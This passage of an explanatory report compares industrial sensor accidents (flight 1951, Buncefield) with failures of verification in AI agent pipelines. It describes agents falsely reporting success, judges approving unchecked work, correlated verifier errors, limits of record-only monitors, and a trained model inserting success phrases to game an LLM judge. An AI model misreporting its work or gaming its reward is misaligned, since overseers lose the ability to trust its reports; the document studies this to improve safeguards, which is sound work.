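- The flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed, are beyond 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is controlling the aircraft's speed.
- The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

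The left altimeter had given false readings since shortly after take-off from Istanbul. These readings could not trigger the mode until the other three conditions were true, much as the stored touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander had no effect until the lander reached 40 metres. At 2,000 feet, the crew had set the flaps to 15 and the autopilot was holding the altitude. When the crew switched the autopilot to a fixed rate of descent, the last condition was met and the engines went to idle.

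### The last 100 seconds

Aircraft landing at Schiphol follow two radio beams, one marking the line of the runway and the other marking the glide path, the sloping route down to it. Pilots normally meet the glide path from below. Air traffic control turned flight 1951 towards the runway late, 5.5 nautical miles out, while it was still at 2,000 feet, which left the aircraft about 170 feet above the glide path. It had to descend steeply and lose speed, so the pilots would have expected the engines to be at idle. Controllers used a similarly short turn on more than half of the approaches to this runway, contrary to their own written rules, which required them to offer the short turn to the crew and clear the aircraft to a lower altitude.

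| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The descent begins and the autothrottle sets the engines to idle |
| 10:24:46 | About 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | About 900 | 158 | The crew select the landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | About 750 | 144 | The speed falls below the value the crew have selected |
| 10:25:47 | About 460 | 107 | The stall warning starts |
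| 10:25:56 | About 350 | Not given | A pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | Not given | The flight data recording ends |

Once on the glide path, the aircraft needed engine thrust to hold its speed, but the autothrottle kept the levers at idle. The autopilot still had the correct height and path. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on that path.

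A wing's lift at a given angle to the oncoming air is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 107 knots the wing would produce only (107/144)², or about 55%, of the lift it produced at 144. The autopilot made up the difference by increasing the angle, which also increased the drag and slowed the aircraft further. Beyond about 20 degrees, this wing's lift falls as the angle increases, and the aircraft stalls. Flight 1951 passed that angle with the autopilot still on.

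Dekker (2023), in a human factors report for the Board, describes the conflict: "the autothrottle was trying to land; the autopilot was trying to fly." Each responded correctly to the height it received. The autothrottle had also stopped protecting the aircraft against flying too slowly, because the landing mode is meant to slow it down.

### Why nothing compared the two heights

This aircraft's Smiths autothrottle could not compare the two altimeters. Software that could already existed for a newer autothrottle from Rockwell Collins, and Boeing had installed that software in new 737s from 2006. It allows the landing mode to start only if the two heights are within 20 feet of each other, and on flight 1951 they differed by nearly 2,000 feet.

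Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but this function doesn't require that information. If the heights disagree, the autothrottle can keep holding the selected speed, and in a real landing the pilots can close the thrust levers themselves.

About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use the new software because it did not run on their Smiths equipment. Turkish Airlines had 52 of these Boeings, and only the last 12 arrived with the comparison installed. Boeing had told airlines in 2006 how to obtain it for the Rockwell Collins system, but no aviation authority required it. The Dutch Safety Board tested the software and found that it could not always prevent the landing mode from starting at the wrong time. The Rockwell Collins software also sometimes acted on heights that the altimeter had labelled unusable.

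The autopilots had their own way of comparing the altimeters. In an incident at Sydney a few weeks after the crash, both autopilots were on and disconnected when the two altimeters disagreed. The first officer of flight 1951 also tried to use both, as the airline usually did for such an approach. The left one would not engage because it had stored the −8 reading, and the attempt disconnected the right one. The crew then re-engaged the right autopilot and continued with it alone, which the visibility allowed. If both had been engaged, the disagreement might have disconnected them and alerted the pilots, so the false reading may have disabled a check that could have exposed it.

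An automatic function that relied on one of two sensors also contributed to two later accidents with another version of the 737, the 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the function used only one on each flight. In both accidents that sensor read far too high, and the function repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and leave the function off when they disagree.

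### What Boeing and the airline already knew

Turkish Airlines had complained to Boeing since 2001 about faulty radio altimeter readings, including negative heights such as −8 feet. Other airlines had the same trouble. Mechanics suspected moisture and corrosion and replaced antennas and fitted seals, but the false heights continued. Between January 2008 and February 2009, the airline's staff recorded 235 altimeter faults in its 52 aircraft, including 16 in the aircraft that crashed.

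The altimeter's built-in test was little help, since the left computer passed it even after the accident. The manufacturer suggested that the transmitted signal might have gone straight from one antenna to the other. That path is shorter than the one to the runway and back, which would explain a reading below zero. Investigators couldn't test this for the flight because the parts were damaged, and they found no single cause.

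Boeing knew that a false height reading could reach the autothrottle. In January 2004 it added a rule to a guide that airlines consult before departure, barring crews from using an autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing if the associated radio altimeter was not working. The rule did not cover an altimeter that failed in flight. In June that year, Boeing's Safety Review Board discussed two flights in which negative height readings had started the landing mode, one at 2,100 feet and one at 1,200. It decided that there was no safety problem, because it judged the fault unlikely to occur below 500 feet and expected pilots to have enough warning to take over.

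The low number of reports seemed to support that decision, but pilots rarely reported these events. Boeing's figures show that, up to the end of 2008, pilots reported seven cases of a false height activating the landing mode in about 44 million flight hours. A separate data recorder showed 148 false heights on the accident aircraft in 1,143 flights over ten months, and the crews had reported only a few of them.

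The flight data recorder held the nine flights before the accident, and on two of them a false height reading had activated the autothrottle's landing mode. On 23 February, on approach to London Heathrow, the crew disconnected the autothrottle after four seconds. A day later, near Damascus, the mode stayed on for 94 seconds and the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before the crew recovered. Neither crew reported the event, either because the fault had not recurred on the return flight or because mechanics could not have reproduced it on the ground. This aircraft had a bad altimeter and was not typical of the fleet, but two unreported activations in nine flights show that the number of reports was a poor measure of the risk.

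The Board also criticised how engineers calculated the risk. They divided the number of failures by all flight hours, although the landing mode can start by mistake only during an approach, which is a small part of a flight.

Boeing's argument that pilots would intervene had some merit. In four more incidents between April and September 2009, crews took over within ten seconds when the landing mode started too early. But by then Boeing had warned every airline that flew the 737, so those pilots had better reason to watch for the problem.

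### What the crew could see

The pilots knew that something was wrong with an altimeter. The false height had set off the landing gear alarm several times during the descent, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". Shortly before the aircraft reached the glide path, the third pilot mentioned the fault again and the captain confirmed it. But no manual or training course explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. With the right-hand autopilot on, the pilots could reasonably have assumed that the left altimeter didn't matter. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that they could not have been expected to work out the danger.

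The word "RETARD" at the top of both pilots' displays was the only sign that pointed to the autothrottle itself. According to Dekker, no indication in the cockpit was unique to the landing mode. Earlier research had also found that pilots do not actively look at these mode messages. For about the first 75 of the last 100 seconds, the engines were idling on an aircraft that was meant to be slowing down, and nothing looked abnormal.

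The Board was more critical of what followed. At 1,000 feet, the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, because they had not yet set the landing flaps or finished the checklist, but they continued. The aircraft was flying too fast for that point in the approach, so the pilots probably did not expect its speed to drop too low. In the 24 seconds before the stall warning, the speed fell by 37 knots, the nose rose well above its usual position, and the frame around the speed figure turned amber and flashed, but nobody remarked on any of these changes.

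This was a training flight for the first officer, and the third pilot was there to point out anything the captain missed while teaching. In those seconds, the captain was reading the checklist aloud, the first officer was answering, and the third pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. The late checklist occupied all three, and none of them noticed the speed. The investigators could not fully explain the lapse, but they noted that the strip of moving figures on a modern display is harder to read at a glance than the pointer on an older, round dial.

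### Nine seconds at idle

The stall warning, called a stick shaker, vibrates the control columns shortly before the wings lose lift. The first officer apparently reacted within a second by pushing his column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then said "I have" to take control, and the first officer probably let go of the levers when they were about halfway forward. The autothrottle was in its landing mode, in which it pulls the levers back as soon as a pilot stops pushing them, and it returned them to idle in about a second.

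One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle almost at once, but the thrust levers stayed at idle for another six or seven seconds. Nobody knows whether the captain had his hand on them. The aircraft had already stalled when a pilot pushed the levers fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began. It stalled between 400 and 450 feet above the ground, and Boeing's test flights showed that recovery takes 500 to 800 feet.

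In simulator tests, pilots could save the aircraft with the normal procedure if they began within about five seconds of the warning. They could wait nine seconds before adding thrust if they disconnected the autopilot immediately and kept the nose low enough to avoid a stall. That manoeuvre lost about 450 feet of altitude, and the warning had started at about 460 feet.

The captain had probably last practised this recovery about 13 years earlier, when he qualified on the 737. European rules did not require pilots to repeat it, and Boeing's written procedure did not make clear that the autothrottle might counteract the recovery. The Board recommended that recurrent training include the recovery and that Boeing and the regulators consider a spoken or other audible low-speed warning.

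## The stuck fuel gauge at Buncefield

The petrol tank that overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005 had a second safeguard, a separate switch near the top that should have shut off the pipeline. The switch was tested periodically, but its test lever was in a position that disabled it. On flight 1951, by contrast, nothing compared the autothrottle's false height with the correct one from the other altimeter. Of the three accidents, Buncefield most resembles a verifier agent that approves work without checking it.

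Two official accounts cover the accident. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which had an independent chair, collected its reports in *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008), but pending criminal trials kept it from publishing much of what it knew about the causes. After the trials, the Competent Authority, a regulator run jointly by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, supplied the rest in *Buncefield* (2011). The regulator's staff investigated for both accounts, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

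### From a stuck gauge to an explosion

Buncefield received fuel through three pipelines and stored it in large tanks. In Tank 912, a gauge measured the level of petrol and a computer displayed it in the control room. The computer had three alarms, set at successively higher levels, and all three relied on the gauge's reading.

At 03:05 the gauge stuck at a reading of about two-thirds full. Petrol kept arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour, but the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none of the alarms could sound.

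| Time | Event | Level according to the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 18:50, Saturday | Petrol begins to flow into Tank 912 | Rising |
| About 01:30, Sunday | Staff finish a stock check and report nothing abnormal | Rising |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks | About two-thirds full |
| 05:20 to 05:37 | The tank begins to overflow (estimates differ) | About two-thirds full |
| 05:38 | A security camera records the first vapour | About two-thirds full |
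| 05:50 to 06:00 | The flow rises to about 890 cubic metres an hour | About two-thirds full |
| 06:01 | The vapour explodes | About two-thirds full |

In May 2006 the investigation manager estimated the spill at over 300 tonnes, or roughly 400,000 litres, based on a calculation that the tank was full at 05:20. The Competent Authority later put the start of the overflow at 05:37 and the spill at over 250,000 litres. The start times explain the difference, because the recorded flow rates give about 400,000 litres from 05:20 and about 260,000 from 05:37. The later estimate is probably better because it comes from the completed investigation.

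Petrol poured out of vents in the tank's roof. To see how it fell, investigators built a full-scale model of one-eighth of the tank top and pumped water over it. Some of the water fell clear of the tank's side, and a stiffening girder around the tank would have thrown off much of the rest. Falling petrol would have broken into droplets and evaporated quickly, and by 06:01 the vapour cloud was about 360 metres across.

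Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and warned the staff, and someone pressed the fire alarm. The alarm also started a pump for firefighting water, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion was far more violent than existing models predicted for vapour in the open.

The explosion killed nobody. The Investigation Board counted 43 people injured, none of them seriously, although the regulator wrote five years later that some had not fully recovered. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days, and about 2,000 people had to leave the area. About 16,500 people worked on the neighbouring industrial estate, so an explosion on a weekday could have been much worse.

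### What the control room could have noticed

Other records contradicted the faulty level reading. The temperature reading for Tank 912 kept rising after 03:05 because the incoming petrol was warmer than the petrol already in the tank. The pipeline operator's records also showed that petrol was still flowing. Investigators used both to prove that the tank had gone on filling. In most of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the log likewise contained evidence of the error before the run ended.

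The supervisors had much less chance of putting this evidence together. They controlled one of the three pipelines, but Tank 912 was filling from one that another company ran from elsewhere. They couldn't see whether fuel was flowing through that pipeline or how fast, and nobody told them when the flow increased shortly before the explosion.

All the tank readings appeared on one screen, which could show only one tank in full at a time. That night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. A second tank was receiving unleaded petrol from another pipeline, and the Competent Authority found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

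The eight supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. Each used the alarm levels differently, and sometimes they let a tank fill past the second or even the third level. The regulator concluded that the depot had "no tank filling system worth its name". Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the measured level didn't fit the filling data, which might have exposed the stuck reading hours before the tank overflowed.

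Even a supervisor who had spotted the problem would have struggled to stop the flow. The screen displayed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it to the valves, and several supervisors didn't know that. Apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to stop this pipeline were to telephone another terminal or have someone use a manual control on the neighbouring site.

### How the high-level switch worked

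Tank 912 had a deck that floated on the petrol to limit evaporation, and a switch that worked independently of the gauge. If the petrol rose too far, the deck would lift a weight hanging from the switch. The weight would raise a magnet, which would operate an electrical contact that sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

A tank should almost never reach that level, so the switch had a lever on its head that let an engineer test it without filling the tank. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold the same model for detecting low levels, so the lever moved in both directions.

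| Lever position | Purpose | Effect on Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Tests a switch that detects high levels | Sets off the alarm and shutdown, whatever the petrol level |
| Horizontal | Normal operation | The rising deck can set off the alarm and shutdown |
| Lowered | Tests a switch that detects low levels | The rising deck cannot set off anything |

The lever's lowered position served no purpose on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, because without one an engineer could leave it down or it could fall. The padlock was missing on the night of the accident, and the Competent Authority doesn't establish whether an engineer left the lever down or it fell.

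This danger was probably greater in the newer design. HSE's *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches*, a checklist for users, describes an older type, sold until 1996, with a small plate that turned into a slot in the switch body. The later type had a protruding lever that relied on the padlock to stay in place. The Competent Authority says that TAV failed to tell customers that the padlock had become more important.

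Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch on 1 July 2004, seems to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and left it off. The regulator says that Motherwell's staff should have been able to rely on TAV to tell them what the padlock was for, but should also have known better. TAV should have asked what the switch was for. The depot's safety report required a formal review whenever someone replaced critical equipment, and a review might have raised the question, but nobody carried one out.

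### Why the tests didn't reveal the fault

To test the switch, an engineer raised the lever and checked that the alarm sounded. The alarm sounded even if the lever had been hanging in the disabled position since the previous test, because raising it moved the magnet as it would on a properly secured switch. Without the padlock, the lever could drop again once the engineer let go. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006 for sites under the major-hazard regulations (COMAH), warns that such a switch can appear to work when tested but still be inoperative in use.

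Engineers test a safeguard periodically because it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and engineers test it every month and repair any fault at once. A fault then lasts about half a month on average, so the switch is out of action about 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, it would be out of action about 5% of the time. More frequent testing brings this benefit only if the test detects the fault and leaves the switch in working order.

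Neither condition held for Tank 912. The test briefly removed the fault it should have detected, then allowed it to return. Even daily tests would have found the switch working each time and could have left it disabled afterward. To find the fault, an engineer would have had to know that the lever's position mattered and check it before and after the test. Lifting the weight with the lever at rest would also have exposed the fault, but the weight hung inside the tank.

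Between tests, nothing showed that the switch was disabled, because a working switch would also have stayed silent while the petrol was below its limit. Similarly, a pipeline that treats the absence of an objection as approval is fail-open, because it approves work even when its verifier cannot object.

### Fourteen faults in about three months

The gauge had stuck 14 times since Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance on 31 August 2005, about once a week. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times supervisors called in Motherwell, which also maintained the gauges, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. The Competent Authority faults Motherwell for never asking why the depot called so often.

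The depot had an electronic defect log, but the supervisors didn't use it consistently, especially for problems they could fix quickly. None of the 14 faults was logged, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. Each repair also removed the evidence that something was wrong. Crews of the Boeing that crashed near Amsterdam had likewise not reported two earlier activations of the landing mode.

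Supervisors knew the gauges were unreliable. One asked for a back-up high-level switch, and some used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. But the depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days, and the supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week. Some of the long hours were by choice, since they resisted the hiring of another colleague to keep their overtime pay. Their handover forms covered only the pipeline they controlled.

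The high-level switches had been neglected before. In April 2004 staff knew that the old switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, but they kept using the tank until a replacement switch arrived in July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

The Competent Authority describes a circular dependence between the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch, in which each fault made the depot depend more on the other safeguard. No manager looked at the two together. Auditors of the depot's safety arrangements had mainly checked that the procedures existed, not whether anyone followed them or whether they worked.

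The gauge and the switch failed for different technical reasons, but the same weak management let both faults persist, which is relevant to whether this was a common-cause failure. With the switch disabled, the tank would overfill if the gauge stuck, unless someone noticed in time.

### What changed afterwards

As the quickest remedy, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from falling below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a padlock or on an engineer who knows what the padlock is for. HSE also ordered the supplier to contact users and issue new instructions, and told depots to check their switches. In June 2010, HSE found that some models it had originally left out could have the same fault.

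In the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), the Board made 25 recommendations. Those closest to the causes of the overflow were these:

- Each tank of petrol should have an automatic system to prevent overfilling that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge.
- Operators should test every part of that system often enough to maintain the required reliability, and should review their testing procedures.
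- The depot receiving the fuel should be able to stop the flow without relying on anyone at a remote site.
- Manufacturers should develop gauges that warn of their own faults by checking measurements and trends.
- Manufacturers should look for ways to detect a dangerously high level without parts inside the tank, so that engineers can inspect and test the equipment more easily.

The first recommendation alone would not have prevented this accident. Tank 912 already had an automatic shutdown with a level switch separate from the gauge, but the switch was disabled, so the shutdown did not work. The Board recognised this problem and asked operators to reassess how well their existing systems worked. It also recommended gas detectors around the tanks. These could have given warning on the night, even with both level devices out of action, by detecting the escaped petrol.

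A court convicted five companies in 2010. It fined Total, which ran the site day to day, £2.6 million and the joint venture that owned the site £1.45 million. It fined Motherwell and TAV £1,000 each. The judge said the failings had less to do with cutting costs than with "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, later industry guidance covers all 25 recommendations. Even so, HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes another petrol overfill, in equipment that recovers fuel vapour. The overfill protection ran on the same control system that operated the equipment, so when that system failed and held the valves open, the protection failed too.

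## What the agent cases and the sensor cases share, and where they differ

A protection system that runs on the same controls as the equipment it guards can fail along with it, as in the 2023 petrol overfill. A verifier agent that reads only the report it is judging has a similar weakness. The table compares five agent cases with the three sensor accidents.

| Case | False signal | Who acted on it | Second source | Why it did not help | What fixed the fault |
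|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev's chess program | Approval of a broken game | The pipeline, which finished the task | The published rules of chess | Reviewers checked little beyond compilation | No fix on record for that run |
| HyperAgent's chart repair | A claim that a test had succeeded | The planner, which closed the task | The tester's note that its output was "just an example" | The planner left the note out | No fix on record |
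| Pull request | "Done", after 225 genuine test passes | The agent, which stopped | The pull request, which still showed conflicts | The agent had not looked at it | A push to the right copy, after the user objected |
| Anthropic's website copy | Features marked as passing | Later sessions, which moved on to other features | The website itself, in a browser | The agent had tested only the code and the server | A browser tool and an order to test as a user would |
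| Proof search | "Not approved", recorded for unreadable replies | The program, which blocked the proofs | Two other verifiers | One missing approval was enough to block a proof | None during the runs |
| Mars Polar Lander (probable cause) | A stored touchdown | The software, which stopped the engines | The landing radar and the latest sensor readings | The software used them only to unlock the shutdown and test the sensors | A line of code that resets the stored signal |
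| Flight 1951 | A height of −8 feet | The autothrottle, which cut the thrust | The right altimeter | The autothrottle did not compare the two | In part, comparison software on newer 737s |
| Buncefield | A level stuck at two-thirds | The supervisors, who let the petrol flow | A separate high-level switch | Its test lever had disabled it | A pin that stops the lever from falling |

### A signal in place of the state

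In every row, the receiver relied on a signal about a condition it had not examined. The receiver usually could not tell from the signal alone that it was false. Two-thirds is a plausible level for a petrol tank, and the message "Done" is the same whether or not the work has reached its destination. The altimeter reading is a partial exception because no aircraft can be 8 feet below the runway, but the autothrottle had no rule for rejecting that value.

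*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors of this kind cannot be detected from the record alone. The paper is about AI systems that drift from their goals, but its reasoning also applies to completion reports. Suppose two runs leave the same record, but the task succeeded in one and failed in the other. A monitor that reads only the record gives both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors doesn't help, because the outcome of any vote among them still depends only on the record. The paper's example is a reference in a bibliography, which can look complete whether or not the cited paper exists. A reader can find out only by searching the literature.

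The proof rules out a monitor that is always right, but a monitor could still be usually right, because true and false reports often differ a little in wording. Advani's word-counting programs used such differences.

In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the record contained the evidence. Claude, which labelled the runs for them, also judged which safeguards could have caught each error.

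| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 70 of 95 |
| A task description with fixed limits, set at the start | 64 of 95 |
| A fresh check of the agents' beliefs against the environment | 41 of 95 |
| Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error | 35 of 95 |

Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the figures are only judgments about old logs, and a judge might overlook the same evidence as the agents. Still, the figures suggest that checking existing records more carefully could improve many pipelines before anyone builds a new source of evidence.

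The second source a verifier needs depends on how the error began. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification". The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective brief in 2. A verifier can catch an invented fact by asking for its source, but it needs the user's original request to notice that the whole team answered the wrong question.

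A second source can also fail because it depends on the same faulty signal, as Buncefield's three alarms did, or because the system has no way to use it to override the false signal, as with the right altimeter on flight 1951 and the radar on Mars Polar Lander.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked where in a computer system the designer should put a check. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network to B, which writes it to its own disk. An error at any of these steps can corrupt the file, and a perfectly reliable network would prevent only the errors that occur in the network.

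Saltzer and colleagues therefore recommend a check at the ends. After writing the file, B reads it back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents. A compares this checksum with that of the original and sends the file again if they differ. Checks along the way can save time by catching errors early, but they can't replace the one at the end.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that applied a checksum to each packet as it travelled between machines, so programmers assumed their transfers were reliable. But one machine on the route occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no checksum applied. It made about one swap per million bytes and over time corrupted some source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printed listings.

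The 225 passing tests in the pull-request case resemble those packet checksums. They showed that the merged code worked on the agent's machine, but the user needed the code in a contributor's repository. The end-to-end check was to open the pull request and see whether it contained the new commit. In the invented shop example, it was a test purchase from the shop.

Saltzer and colleagues also point out that ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified a sending program when its message had reached the other computer. This was of little use, because the program needed to find out whether the other computer had acted on the message. They concluded that the useful acknowledgement has to come from the receiving application, in the form "I did it" or "I didn't".

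A language-model agent's report that it has completed a task is unreliable, because the agent may write "I did it" after a failed save. An ordinary program sends that message when it reaches a particular line of code, and a programmer can inspect the conditions for reaching it. A designer who follows the end-to-end argument should therefore treat the agent's acknowledgement as an intermediate check and place the final check in the repository, database or shop.

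The argument has two limits here. A file transfer can start again because A still has the original, but a lander can't restart its descent after hitting the ground. When an action is irreversible, the decisive check has to come just before it. A check at the end also does little to locate the fault. If a test purchase fails after ten subtasks, somebody still has to work out which subtask went wrong, and language models did this badly on the Who&When runs. Intermediate checks are therefore useful even if the final check would catch every error.

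### Two checks with a shared cause

Designers often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. The second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

Suppose two checks each miss 7% of bad results. If their misses are independent, both checks miss the same bad result 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.49%, of the time. But suppose 60% of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a report that misleads both, and so always coincide. These shared misses make up 0.6 × 7%, or 4.2%, of all bad results. The remaining misses, 2.8% of bad results for each check, are independent and coincide 0.028 × 0.028, or about 0.08%, of the time. Both checks therefore miss about 4.3% of bad results, nearly nine times as many as if all their misses were independent.

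| Number of checks | Bad results that pass, per 1,000, if misses are independent | Bad results that pass, per 1,000, if 60% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 5 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 42 |

Because of the shared cause, a third check would add almost no benefit. Reducing the shared part from 60% to 30% would help far more, because two checks would then let through about 23 bad results per 1,000.

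Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The numbers here are illustrative, and 60% is very high for hardware. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses values up to about 10% for sensors. But two verifiers that read only the same false message could easily share most of their misses.

Extra checks can also reject more good work. If each check wrongly rejects 7% of good results and either can block a result, two independent checks reject 13.5%. With the same 60% overlap, they reject 9.7%, because they often make the same mistake. The proof search shows the drawback of letting any verifier block a result. Mars Polar Lander had a similar rule, under which a false signal from any of its three legs could stop the engines.

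### Programs and models that fail alike

Some engineers had proposed that separate programmers write several versions of a critical program and that the system follow the majority. They assumed that the programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They used the same specification but worked separately. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

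Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of these shared failures came from similar mistakes by the students, while others came from different mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs.

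The experiment used student programmers and only one problem. It shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates exaggerates the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless.

Language models have more in common than those students, since their developers often use similar training data and methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

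A verifier from another company may help less than a designer expects. After controlling for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on Helm, and about 7 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% on Helm applies only when both models are wrong, so it is not the beta factor from the worked example. Its effect on a verifier depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose a verifier answers the question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the worker gets wrong, and gives the worker's answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the worker's wrong answers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges in this way, the judges overrated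 models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever they had made a mistake themselves.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that fail more independently. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could shorten two models' answers together. If the compressed pair takes up little more space than one compressed answer, the texts share many patterns. They corrected for the mix of characters by repeating the measurement on shuffled text, then compared the result with the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

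Pairs that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A comparison based on the meaning of the answers showed almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The relationship was weak. The rank correlation was about −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and the similarity in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

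These studies tested models that answered questions without tools, so they don't measure how often two working verifiers miss the same false report. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole agents, including their instructions, tools and memory. Their suggestion fits the cases in the table. A verifier that uses the same model as the worker but opens the repository has evidence the worker's message lacks, while a model from another company that reads only the message can be just as wrong. Using different models does sometimes help, as when GPT-5.4 rejected three proofs that Gemini had approved.

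### Rewards for claiming success

Training can push a model towards false reports of success, but a sensor faces no such pressure. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, documents a case. The team trained a model to imitate computer environments by predicting the output a real machine would return for an agent's action, such as a terminal command. Developers can then train agents without running a real machine.

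In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce outputs that earned high scores. An LLM judge rated each predicted output from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. For some of the data, a program also checked whether the output was correct. The team gave the judge's ratings nine times the weight of the program's results.

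The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

This model was a simulator, not a worker agent reporting on its own task. But in a simulated terminal, such a phrase is a false tool result, and even an honest worker would rely on that kind of evidence.

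The team used three remedies. They based part of the reward on the program's verdict, which praise could not influence. They gave the judge new instructions to require an exact match wherever the output had only one correct form. They also passed only the marked prediction to the judge, so the model's reasoning could not affect the score. They report that training was stable with the overall reward design, but not how often the phrases appeared or how much each remedy reduced them.

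Yang and colleagues cite this case and an earlier one, in which an assistant trained with SALMON learned to add remarks calling its own answers helpful or perfect. But they also cite a test in which fixed persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4. The reward for confident wording therefore depends heavily on the judge. Tang and colleagues proposed that ordinary training makes coding agents overstate their success, but this is still a hypothesis, which Yang and colleagues suggest testing.

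A fuel gauge does not change its behaviour because an engineer tests it, but a model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to avoid detection instead of reporting accurately. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about their own FaithDetector. A developer who uses a check as a training reward needs a separate check, not used in training, to find out whether the reports have improved.

### Rates, goals and second readings

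Engineers can estimate how often a type of sensor fails and set a test interval accordingly. Li and colleagues propose a similar calculation for agents. Suppose each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p* when the earlier units are correct. A stretch of *L* units is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. To keep that above a target *τ*, the longest stretch between checks is

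*L** = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Probability that a unit is correct (*p*) | Longest stretch between checks if *τ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 units |
| 0.95 | 13 units |
| 0.99 | 68 units |

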